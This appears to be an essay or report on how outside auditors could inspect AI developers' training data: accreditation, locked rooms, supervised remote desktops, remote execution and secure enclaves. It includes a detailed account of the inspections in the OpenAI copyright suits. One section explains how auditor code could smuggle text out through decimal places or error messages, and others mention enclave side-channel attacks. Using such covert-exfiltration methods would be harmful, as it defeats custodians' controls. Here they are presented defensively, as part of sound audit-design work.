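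The organisations that employ auditors also need accreditation, because they store the working notes and decide what to publish. Britain accredits the bodies that host data. The UK Statistics Authority's *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* (2026), which closed in October, proposed that these bodies disclose past security incidents, including those that led to no regulatory action. An AI scheme could require the same of auditing firms. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. This overseer would be modelled on the board the US set up to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

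### How much of the plan the developer should see

In Britain the data owner normally has to agree to a project before the panel considers it. If a developer had the same right and read the full application, it would learn which books or websites the auditor planned to search for, and could delete them before the audit.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this kind of conflict a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. They compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine controls worked. They also give the case for telling developers more about the tests. After an outside group tested one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the testers find more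 if it had known more about their approach.

For training data, the approving body could read the full plan and give the developer only what it needs to prepare for the audit and judge the security risk, such as the datasets, the software and the names of the team. The developer could still explain its file formats and filters without knowing the search terms.

Keeping the method secret makes it harder for others to judge the quality of the audit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an "evaluator accreditation scheme" could help in the long term. An accreditation body would assess outside evaluators and approve those that met a quality threshold, so the public could have some confidence in an evaluation without seeing the tests. Bucknall and colleagues see an early form of such a scheme in the European Commission's power to appoint independent experts under the AI Act.

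The proposal is only a few lines long and doesn't specify who would run the scheme, where the threshold would lie or how an evaluator could lose approval. Accreditation would also be evidence only of an evaluator's general standard, and good auditors sometimes do poor work. Auditors of training data could reduce this weakness by publishing their search terms and code after the audit, when the developer can no longer use them to prepare.

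### Who should accredit

The developer is the worst choice of approver because it could refuse anyone, as the Census Bureau can. Voluntary agreements already work much like this. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluators have very little bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse the agreement.

A regulator has legal authority and can arrange security vetting. In the EU, national regulators already vet the researchers who request data from large online platforms. The political risk is that a government might be lenient with a national champion or send hostile auditors to a foreign company. The UK Statistics Authority addresses this risk in its *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018), where it undertakes to accredit people free from organisational, political or personal interests.

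An independent panel like the British one looks best, but its approval would have to guarantee access to the data, which the British panel's does not. The Digital Economy Act permits public authorities to share data but doesn't oblige them to, so a data owner can refuse a project the panel has approved. A panel for AI audits with the same limits would accredit auditors whom no developer let in. To prevent this, either a law would have to require access, or developers would have to promise in advance to admit anyone the panel approved.

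Developers could hold a minority of the seats on the panel, as data providers do in Britain. They could also object to a particular auditor over security or a conflict of interest, but the panel should make the decision and publish its reasons.

### Journalists, small groups and critics

The main objection to accreditation is that it favours established institutions. A British applicant has to give an organisation's name and a work email address to open an account, which may prevent a freelance journalist from applying. US applicants need a US institution and often have to pay for a place in the secure room. Small campaign groups can't wait months for approval, and an accreditor who wants to reject a troublesome critic can find a respectable reason to do it.

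Defenders of accreditation can reply that it restricts only access to confidential data. Nobody needs permission to test a public chatbot, interview former employees or criticise a company. The current system is also more closed, since developers choose their auditors privately and don't have to explain a refusal. If accreditors published their criteria and their reasons for refusals, a rejected critic could challenge them.

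The requirements can also be modest. Britain offers free training and accepts experience in place of a degree, and the UK Statistics Authority has proposed cutting the required experience from three years to two. Provisional accreditation helps small groups less, because the supervisor must work for the same organisation as the applicant. An AI scheme could drop that condition and let a journalist work under an accredited auditor from a university.

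Letting outsiders send questions to an accredited auditor, instead of seeing the data themselves, would help a novelist who wants to know about her own books, but recent evidence suggests it would give critics little control. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied documents from 12 African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. African groups often supplied data, language skills and test tasks while outside institutions controlled the computing and the overall method. Groups that designed an evaluation but didn't control the resources behind it achieved partial independence at most.

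In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any of the models.

The study covers tests of models, and its sample includes only well-documented projects. Still, the groups in it mostly lacked computing power, money and a say over the method, and accreditation alone wouldn't provide these. A scheme meant to include small groups would have to pay for their computing and let them choose the questions and publish the answers.

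An AI accreditation scheme would also have to protect auditors after an unwelcome report. The proposed British criteria would let the authority withdraw accreditation from a researcher who has "brought the accreditation scheme into disrepute". In an AI scheme, a developer could argue that any auditor who embarrassed it had done this, so the rules should limit withdrawal to specific misconduct, such as leaking data or hiding a conflict of interest.

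## Inspecting the data in a locked room or on a supervised machine

Approved auditors can read the data themselves in a locked room with an offline computer, or through a remote desktop, which shows them the screen of a distant machine that the custodian supervises. In either setting they can open a file, notice something odd and look for more like it. That is much harder when they have to send in code and wait for results.

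Lawyers and experts for novelists and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright have been inspecting its training data since 2024. Court filings from both sides describe the practical problems in detail, though the two sides agree on little about the inspections.

### The locked room

The rules for locked rooms come from lawsuits over software, in which one side's experts have to read the other's source code. The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), drafted for the Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI, is typical. The code sits on a computer with no network connection. Visitors give five business days' notice and leave phones, laptops and flash drives outside. They can type notes on a second computer but may not copy code into them. The company can watch them from outside the room, but only to make sure nobody is copying. Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts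 have access, and they can ask for a reasonable number of printouts.

A hacker can't reach a computer that isn't on a network, and auditors without phones can't photograph the screen. They can still remember what they read, which matters much more for a trade secret that fits in one sentence than for a table of counts.

Auditors in the room can read anything on the computer and run any program installed on it. They can't look something up online or show a passage to an absent colleague, and they usually can't stay past closing time. The main burden is people's time, because experts have to travel to the room and the developer has to staff it.

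A bigger problem is that training data doesn't fit on the computer in the room. The law firm Sterne Kessler compares the roughly 100 million lines of code in the Facebook app with the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. To search that much data, the computer needs a connection to much larger machines, so it is no longer strictly offline.

### The supervised remote desktop

With a remote desktop, the auditor's computer sends only keystrokes and mouse movements to the custodian's server, which runs the programs and sends back a picture of the desktop. The custodian turns off copying, printing and file transfer between the two machines, asks for a second login code, accepts connections only from approved places, and can record the whole session. The Office for National Statistics lets researchers use its less sensitive datasets in much this way.

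With a remote desktop, auditors can leave a search running overnight and check it from their own office in the morning, and a librarian or linguist can join for an afternoon without travelling. The custodian has to pay for servers, software and support staff, but it would need most of these for a locked room too once the data is large, so a remote desktop is probably cheaper overall.

The custodian can't see who else is near the auditor's screen or whether a phone is filming it. The custodian can display the auditor's name across the screen, which would help to trace a leaked photograph but wouldn't undo the leak.

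Auditors also have reason to worry if the developer is the custodian, because the developer can see from the session recording every search the auditors ran and every file they opened.

A remote desktop seems secure enough for ordinary web pages, most of which anyone can read online. A locked room makes more sense for filter settings, instructions for making weapons, and anything else that would do damage if a single page leaked.

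### The inspection rules in the OpenAI cases

In September 2024, a group of authors including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed with OpenAI on how their representatives would inspect its training data. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let outsiders see this data before. The inspection was to take place in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the agreement, which required a computer with no connection to the internet or other networks.

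Lawyers in other cases borrowed from the *Tremblay v. OpenAI* protocol. Anthropic and the authors suing it jointly proposed similar terms in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025). These provided for a secure room, a computer without internet access and a file listing what the training data contained.

The New York Times, the New York Daily News and several of the Daily News's sister papers negotiated their own version, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 4 October 2024. It combined the two settings, with visitors sitting in a secure room and their laptop connected to a host computer that held the data. The court's *Stipulation and Order re* (2024) sets out the rules.

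| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identification | OpenAI receives each visitor's name five business days before the first visit. Visitors sign a non-disclosure agreement, show government photo ID and sign a log each day |
| Devices | No phones, computers, cameras or drives in the room |
| Notes | Visitors may note counts, file sizes, match scores and which files they found, but may not copy any training data or encrypt their notes |
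| Copying | Visitors save the excerpts they need in a "Print Request" folder. OpenAI has seven business days to supply them or object, and the court settles disputes |
| Software | Visitors supply extra tools at their own expense seven days ahead, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse them |
| Monitoring | OpenAI may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying, and provides a private room nearby with internet access |
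| Hours | 8.30 am to 5 pm on business days, with searches running overnight by arrangement |

At the end of each day, visitors could copy their notes onto a drive under OpenAI's supervision and take them away. They could therefore leave that evening with a count of matching articles, which a statistical office would have checked before releasing. OpenAI could delay the release of excerpts, but it had no right to withhold numbers.

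Only people cleared for material marked "attorneys' eyes only" could see the data or the notes, so a newspaper couldn't simply print what its experts had found.

The monitoring rules covered people watching the room but did not specify whether OpenAI's engineers, who ran the host computer, could look at the searches on it.

### The newspapers' inspection

The newspapers' lawyers and experts started work in mid-October 2024, in what the judge had called a "sandbox". By 1 November they had spent 27 person-days there, according to a joint letter giving the judge both sides' positions. The newspapers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, which cost them many hours of access. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software, installed other packages late or incorrectly, and shut down searches that were still running. They had already found millions of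 their works in the data but did not know how many more it contained.

OpenAI blamed the newspapers' consultants, writing that they had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches and that the disruptions stopped once they followed its advice on managing the load. It said the consultants had also asked for hundreds of irrelevant tools, including map and audio software and some programs that did not exist. It also said it had offered the data since June on effectively the same terms, but the newspapers had not come to inspect it until October.

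OpenAI also said the data came to several hundred terabytes of text in no particular order, far too much to hand over. It said it had copied the data to a storage system for the plaintiffs' exclusive use and set up a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on larger hardware), a private network connection and hundreds of software tools.

Both accounts could be true. A badly written search can bring a file system down, but a system built for outsiders should stop one search from freezing all the others. OpenAI added that every other group of plaintiffs had worked without trouble. But in January 2025 the *Tremblay* plaintiffs complained about the speed too. According to Sterne Kessler, they had cancelled a search of one dataset for one of their works because it would have taken more than six hours. At that speed, searching for 100 books one at a time would take at least 25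 days of continuous running. A better program would look for all 100 in a single pass, so the searchers could have fixed part of the problem themselves.

In the joint letter, the newspapers also asked the judge to order OpenAI to identify which of their works it had used. OpenAI replied that the newspapers' formal requests covered nearly 20 million works and amounted to almost 500 million separate questions. It had offered to run some of the searches itself, but said the newspapers had not sent the information it needed.

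On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, reports that a week's worth of results was lost and that the newspapers described the loss as accidental. By then the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data since the start of the month (Austin, 2024). OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the newspapers could not use the results to work out where OpenAI had used their articles in building its models.

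OpenAI gives a different explanation in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says a change to the machine that the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the newspapers were wrongly using to store their searches. OpenAI maintains that "no actual data was lost" and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

Neither side disputes that the folder structure was lost, and it was a large part of the evidence. A copied article with no record of its location proves that the article was somewhere in the collection, but not which dataset held it or which models were trained on it. Repeating the searches was also slow, since a single one could take hours.

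### What came of the inspections

After the erasure, the newspapers spent three more months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run for them. In the *Tremblay* case, by contrast, a judge ordered OpenAI on 28 January 2025 to give the suing authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. OpenAI had objected that the dataset would end up on a less secure system. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that, in response, the court ordered the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal and kept the size of the dataset secret.

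With their own copy of the data, the authors' lawyers could choose their computers and back up their results, but they also became responsible for preventing a leak. Few developers would agree to hand over a copy in a voluntary audit. A neutral host could offer auditors most of the same benefits without giving them the data.

By September 2026 the newspapers and other publishers in the combined New York case had listed more than 10.8 million works. According to OpenAI's brief, as described by PPC Land, the publishers' own experts say the company used 6.3 million of them in training. OpenAI argues there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million.

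The Times and the Daily News group are asking the judge to rule only on articles that match OpenAI's copy in two ways. At least 80% of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share 16 consecutive words. The publishers would leave weaker matches to a jury.

An inspection covers only files that still exist. In October 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages, including some about its deletion of material from Library Genesis, a pirate library, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). An inspector could not have learned what the deleted files contained by searching the remaining ones.

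Courts can also limit which files the plaintiffs see. In a case against Meta, the judge limited the plaintiffs to the refined data because the raw data was much larger than the datasets Meta had used. An auditor would have needed the raw data to find out what a filter had removed.

In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, arguing that the inspection could have been avoided. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI had told the judge that it did "not currently have tools to search" the training data efficiently. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say she ordered the sandbox because of that statement. In April 2026 an OpenAI employee testified about an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The newspapers say this testimony shows that OpenAI had already built and used tools to search its training data for their articles. They want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts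 spent in the room.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the claims "blatantly false allegations" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its formal reply, the company accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

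The public version of the newspapers' motion blacks out most of the testimony, so outsiders can't tell how capable the tools were. The newspapers' description suggests that OpenAI built them to stop ChatGPT from reproducing articles word for word. A tool made for that job might not produce a full list of the articles in the data. But even an incomplete search tool would have been useful to people waiting hours for results.

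The request for penalties was still pending on 4 September 2026, when both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The court had not ruled on those summary judgment requests by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### Training data and chat logs

Much of the later dispute in the case concerned ChatGPT's conversation logs, the records of what users typed and what the chatbot answered. The newspapers wanted the logs to find out how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. The training data is instead relevant to whether OpenAI copied the articles to build its models. Conversations become training data only if the developer later trains a model on them.

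The logs raise different privacy concerns because they contain what people told a chatbot in private. The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations, and the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million with identifying details removed. The first version of these logs, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge called it "unusable". In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

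The two disputes overlapped once. In May 2026 the newspapers asked about a set of 78 million conversations that the court had ordered OpenAI to produce. OpenAI answered that the set had been on the newspapers' training data machine since April 2025. The list of files that came with the machine had not made the newspapers aware of this, and they accuse OpenAI of either burying the set there or losing track of it.

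### Terms for a better inspection

Auditors should test their tools before anyone travels. They could put all their software into one package, try it on a small sample of the data or on mock data (artificial data with the same structure), and then give it to the developer to check and install. This would have avoided most of the hundreds of separate requests in San Francisco. The test should include a search for a few dozen documents that both sides know are in the sample. If the search misses any, the auditors can fix it without losing a day in the room. The time allowed for the inspection should start only after the test succeeds.

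The access agreement should specify computing power as the speed at which a program can read the data. The newspapers' protocol called for "sufficient" tools, which gave them little to hold OpenAI to. An agreement could instead require that a program be able to read the entire collection within 24 hours. For 300 terabytes, the system would have to deliver about 3.5 gigabytes a second, which the auditors can measure on the first morning. Each search should also have a resource cap, so that a faulty one fails without stopping the rest. Sterne Kessler suggests shortcuts for some questions, such as comparing works against an index of digital fingerprints or, for music, using audio-matching software.

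Before the inspection, the developer should also disclose in a signed statement its search tools and any searches it has already run on the data. Auditors could then use the developer's tools alongside their own and compare the results. Disclosure could also spare them the kind of delay the newspapers faced when they spent well over a year trying to find out what Project Giraffe was.

The auditors' code and results need a backup that the developer's engineers cannot erase. A neutral host could save a copy every night, including file names and folders, on storage that nobody can overwrite during the audit. The auditors could also encrypt the copy, since it would stay inside the secure environment and would not give them a way to take data out. OpenAI's ban on encrypted notes is reasonable for notes that leave the building, because an encrypted file could hide stolen text, but such a ban is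 unnecessary for the backup.

Preventing the developer from watching the searches is harder. Someone has to keep the machines running, and support staff can learn a lot about the searches when they investigate a fault. OpenAI, for example, concluded partly from its own investigation that the newspapers' searches were malformed. The developer also has a legitimate interest in catching auditors who copy trade secrets. As a compromise, an independent administrator could run the machines, show the developer only how much computing each job uses, and keep the full record of searches sealed. If the developer suspected a breach, it could ask an arbiter to open the relevant part of the record.

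## Running the auditor's code without showing the data

The newspapers' experts in the OpenAI case worked directly on the data. With remote execution, auditors instead write a program and send it to the custodian, whose computers run it on the real data and return only checked results. The auditors never see the data, so they can't memorise or photograph it, but the custodian has to worry about what their program does.

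### How OpenSAFELY works

Family doctors (GPs) in England hold records on almost everyone in the country. Earlier attempts to collect these records in a central database and send out copies worried people so much that 3 million opted out of research, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford University group that leads work on OpenSAFELY. The group developed OpenSAFELY during the COVID-19 pandemic so that the records would not have to move. They stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two companies that already store them for GPs.

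A study goes through seven steps:

1. NHS England, which controls the service's data, approves the project.
2. The researcher writes code on mock data, which has the same tables and columns as the real records but random contents. OpenSAFELY's software generates it on the researcher's own computer.
3. One part of the code selects patients and facts about them, in a query language made for the purpose. Another part, in Python, R or Stata, produces the tables and graphs.
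4. Once the code runs without errors on the mock data, the researcher submits it through a website.
5. The system bundles the code with the software it needs and runs it on the real records inside the data centre.
6. The researcher looks at the resulting tables, graphs and error logs through a remote desktop. The system blocks very large files and some file types.
7. If the researcher wants to take a result away, two trained people check it first, usually in less than a week.

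Researchers can therefore see a summary table and correct their code without waiting for the output check. They never see a patient's record, even with the name removed, because OpenSAFELY warns that someone could find a celebrity's whole medical history by searching for facts that are already public. A few people still have to see individual records. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* describes four levels of access. Only the record companies' developers can open the raw files, and a small number of OpenSAFELY staff can open versions without names to maintain the system and check data quality.

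OpenSAFELY also keeps a permanent public log of who ran code on patients' records, when they ran it, and who released the results. Researchers can keep their code private while they develop it, but OpenSAFELY publishes it when they share their results, and no later than 12 months after they first ran it on real records. It also publishes the lists of clinical terms that researchers use to define a condition. Britain's registers of accredited projects disclose less. Publishing the code also lets others reuse it, and more and more people in England and abroad are doing so, according to the Bennett Institute (2026).

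An audit of training data could copy most of this, including the log. But OpenSAFELY also limits researchers to a set of prepared variables, such as test results and diagnoses. That works because doctors enter much of a medical record as standard codes. A web crawl has no such codes, so an auditor's program has to read the full text, and the custodian has to check the program and its results more carefully.

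Remote execution also works only while the custodian is willing to keep the service running. As of January 2026, researchers had temporarily lost access to the records at Optum because the company and NHS England had not agreed on funding.

### Automatic checks at LISSY

LIS, a data centre in Luxembourg, runs a long-established remote execution system called LISSY for household surveys on income and wealth from many countries. Users register for a year at a time and submit programs in one of four statistical packages. LIS says aggregated results usually come back within a couple of minutes.

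LISSY is this fast because software does most of the checking. It scans each program for commands that could display individual households, such as "print" in the package SAS or "list" in Stata, and then scans the results. If it finds something suspicious or the output is too long, it holds the job until a staff member has looked at it. Users get only plain text. To combine the surveys with a file of their own, they have to email that file to staff for approval.

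LIS also provides small artificial sample files for debugging programs, but warns users not to draw conclusions from them.

A list of forbidden commands suits survey statistics, where users mostly need standard tables and regressions, but it would be weak protection for training data. An auditor's search program has to process text, and its programmer could copy a page into the results in many ways without using the word "print". A developer could still use LISSY's method if auditors chose from a menu of approved programs, such as one that counts the documents containing a given phrase, and supplied only the phrases.

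### A demonstration on training data

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has adapted remote execution for AI companies. Its free program PySyft lets an outsider write Python code using mock data and submit the code to the owner of the real data, who can approve it, refuse it or ask for changes.

In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the data owner was EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group that hosted a dataset of more than 200,000 documents. Most came from two public collections. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) added non-public documents about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and RSV, a common respiratory virus. These three fairly harmless biological agents stood in for dangerous ones. An evaluator then tried to find out, without reading the dataset, whether it contained information about these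 three agents.

OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024) describes two servers. The evaluator can reach only the first, which holds fake data. The real data is on the second, inside the lab's network. The lab's representative reviews each program and carries the results back by hand. OpenMined published the code as two notebooks, one for someone playing a representative of a fictional AI lab and one for the outside evaluator.

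The evaluator's program ranked documents by how often they used the search terms, giving more weight to terms that were rare in the collection. Because the relevant documents were known in advance, OpenMined could measure how well the ranking worked.

| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
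| influenza | 21% | 57% |

OpenMined considers this good enough because the aim was a yes-or-no answer. But nearly any web crawl includes mentions of influenza, so an auditor would learn very little from a "yes". An auditor would more likely ask how many documents explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the errors matter for that count. The influenza search returned 0.03% of the documents. At the same rate, a search of a billion documents would return 300,000, about 237,000 of them irrelevant.

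In a real audit, nobody would have a list of correct answers to check the results against, so OpenMined concluded that evaluators must measure their method's accuracy before submitting it. The evaluator could not read the documents the program had wrongly returned, because EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary. OpenMined suggests that a developer could release a small sample in such cases.

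The demonstration showed that the steps work on a language model's training data. It was not an audit of a commercial model, and EleutherAI had no reason to hide anything. OpenMined did not resolve how an evaluator could be sure that the owner had run the agreed program on the promised data.

### Trials with companies' real data

OpenMined had already used PySyft on confidential company data in 2023, for the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online companies formed after a terrorist live-streamed his attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Four outside researchers sent programs to the video site Dailymotion and to LinkedIn, which ran them on logs of how people had used their recommendation systems. The first researcher collected basic statistics on both datasets, and the later researchers built their projects on those statistics.

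*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the researchers investigated one of their questions, whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They sent Dailymotion their code and an explanation of the method, and the company reviewed both before letting the code run. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

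Differential privacy protected the results by adding random noise to them. Each answer used up part of a "privacy budget" set by the company. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's account for the UK government, the software enforced this budget automatically, but organisations still needed OpenMined's help to run a pilot on private data.

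This method would suit only some audits of training data. An auditor could estimate the share of pages in Amharic, but couldn't find out whether the data includes a particular novel, because the noise is meant to hide the presence of any single record. A developer that set a small privacy budget could also end the audit after a few questions.

According to the OpenMined account, privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". The evidence for that is thin, because the trials involved only two willing companies and four researchers. Unlike the EleutherAI demonstration, the trials covered systems in public use, but the researchers examined records of what those systems had recommended, not the data used to train them.

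### Hiding the auditor's questions from the developer

In all these systems, the custodian can read the auditor's code. Remote execution therefore solves at most half of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe. It hides the training data from the auditor, but the developer will want to read the auditor's program to check that it won't leak any data. The developer may then see the auditor's search terms, since the program may contain them.

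A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, can help with this. It is a part of a computer that the processor seals off from everything else, including the people who run the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
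2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who opened the machine and read its memory would find only scrambled data.
3. As the enclave loads its software, the system computes a fingerprint of each layer. Changing any part of the software would change its fingerprint.
4. The chip signs a report of these fingerprints. This is called attestation.
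5. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has agreed to. If the software is public, a party can build its own copy and compute the fingerprints itself.
6. If they match, each party sends in its confidential material through an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read. The enclave runs the agreed program, sends out the result and shuts down.

In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that compares two numbers and outputs only the richer person's name, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

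Attestation proves which program ran, but that program could still be designed to deceive, so both sides must be able to trust the code. This is difficult if the code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

For many questions about training data, the auditor wouldn't need to hide any code. The program could be public and only count documents that match a list, which the auditor would encrypt before sending it to the enclave. The developer could read the whole program without learning which novels were on the list. The developer would still want to limit the list's length, because an auditor with millions of guesses could test for a lot of personal information.

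### Two trials with enclaves

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried this approach in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe testing GPT-2, an old public model used in place of Anthropic's own, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the code by hand, and the evaluator could see how the model was built.

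The first trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

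The technical report gives more caveats. Some of Google's code for running the model was too hard to rewrite with public components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect all of that code nor confine it to approved functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude against them. In this trial the cloud company belonged to the same group as the developer under test, and it also helped to check the attestation. AVERI therefore depended on Google's honesty more than the phrase "cannot see" suggests. An auditor of training data should insist on a cloud company unrelated to the developer and verify the attestation itself.

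Researchers have also extracted secrets from older enclaves by measuring side effects of a computation, such as its timing, or by causing faults in the chip. The party that starts an enclave can also switch it off, so the developer should not host it.

Trask and colleagues reported that computing speed fell by less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than the hardware did. However, the Gemini trial ran on a single graphics processor, and the largest models would need many enclaves working together. Brundage and colleagues had written in January 2026 that such methods needed to become significantly more efficient before they would be practical for frontier AI.

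A search of training data should be easier to scale up than a test of a large model, because each enclave could search its own share of the files and the auditor could add up the counts. Nobody in these trials tried this. An enclave also can't verify that the files it receives are the ones used to train the model.

Hospitals have a similar need when they test medical AI. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service that tests medical AI models on patient data inside enclaves, without revealing the data or the model's code, according to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026).

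### Errors that mock data can't reveal

Mock data has the same columns as the real data but none of its irregularities. Suppose an auditor writes a program to search for 50-word passages from a novel. The program works on mock data but finds nothing in the real collection, because the developer's software changed the quotation marks, cut books into short pieces or stored the text as numbers. The auditor then wrongly reports that the novel is absent.

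To prevent this, the auditor's first program could report how long the documents are, how they are stored, and which characters and languages they contain. The first researcher in the Christchurch Call trials did something like this. A test search for known documents, as in an inspection, would catch many of the remaining errors, provided the custodian runs it on real data.

### Unexpected findings

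An auditor who can't read the data will find it hard to notice anything they weren't looking for. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach, for example, would probably not have written a program in advance to look for forged records. Bucknall and colleagues similarly say that asking whether a dataset contains a particular item may be enough to find copyright violations, but not to explore the dataset for every kind of harmful content.

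The Bennett Institute sees an advantage in this limit, because researchers who have to write their code first are less able to keep adjusting it until they get a result they like. That is a good reason for an auditor to fix the main tests in advance. Otherwise, the developer will accuse the auditor of running tests until one turned up a problem. But the auditor also needs time to explore. They could read a random sample in a locked room, write programs based on what they found, and run these on the whole collection.

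### Refusals and false results

Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's workflow has so far let the owner approve or deny every question. They want laws requiring companies to accept important research projects that the companies would rather decline. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* concedes that running auditors' queries for them can limit the auditors' ability to produce and verify their own results.

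An independent reviewer could approve or refuse the code instead, and the public log could list refused programs as well as those that ran. As at OpenSAFELY, the log could show each run immediately and the code later, in this case after the audit.

### Code that smuggles data out

A dishonest auditor could hide text in an innocent-looking result. If every letter becomes a two-digit number, an average with 12 decimal places can hold six letters. A table of 1,000 such averages could carry about 1,000 words, enough to describe how a developer filters its data. Error messages can also leak text, because a failing program often prints the text it was working on. A list of approved functions blocks network access but doesn't prevent these leaks, because the results still have to be released.

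The custodian can round every figure, limit how many figures a program returns, and replace error messages with standard codes. Rounding does little harm to an audit, because hardly any finding about trillions of tokens depends on the twelfth decimal place. Replacing error messages is more of a nuisance, since they are often the quickest way to find out why a program failed on the real data.

### Comparing the three methods

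According to sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, statistical offices began with secure rooms and offered remote execution alongside them, and remote desktops have since become common. A large audit of training data would probably need more than one of these methods.

| | Locked room | Supervised remote desktop | Remote execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors see | The real data | The real data, on a screen | Mock data and checked results |
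| Following up a surprise | Immediately | Immediately | With a new program, and often a new review |
| Main risk of a leak | Memory and handwritten notes | Someone filming the screen | Data hidden in results or error messages |
| What the developer can learn about the search | Whatever the computer records | The whole session, if it keeps the recording | All the code, unless an enclave hides part of it |
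| Main cost | Travel and supervision | Servers and support staff | Making mock data and reviewing code |
| Best use in an audit | Reading filter settings and dangerous material | Reading samples of ordinary web pages | Counting and searching across the whole collection |

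## Checking that the data shown is the data the model was trained on

In February 2020, Facebook gave academics one of the largest social science datasets ever built, through a research consortium called Social Science One. *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* (Price, 2020) reports that the dataset held more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook, including what kinds of people viewed, liked or shared each one. Researchers used it to study how false news spreads.

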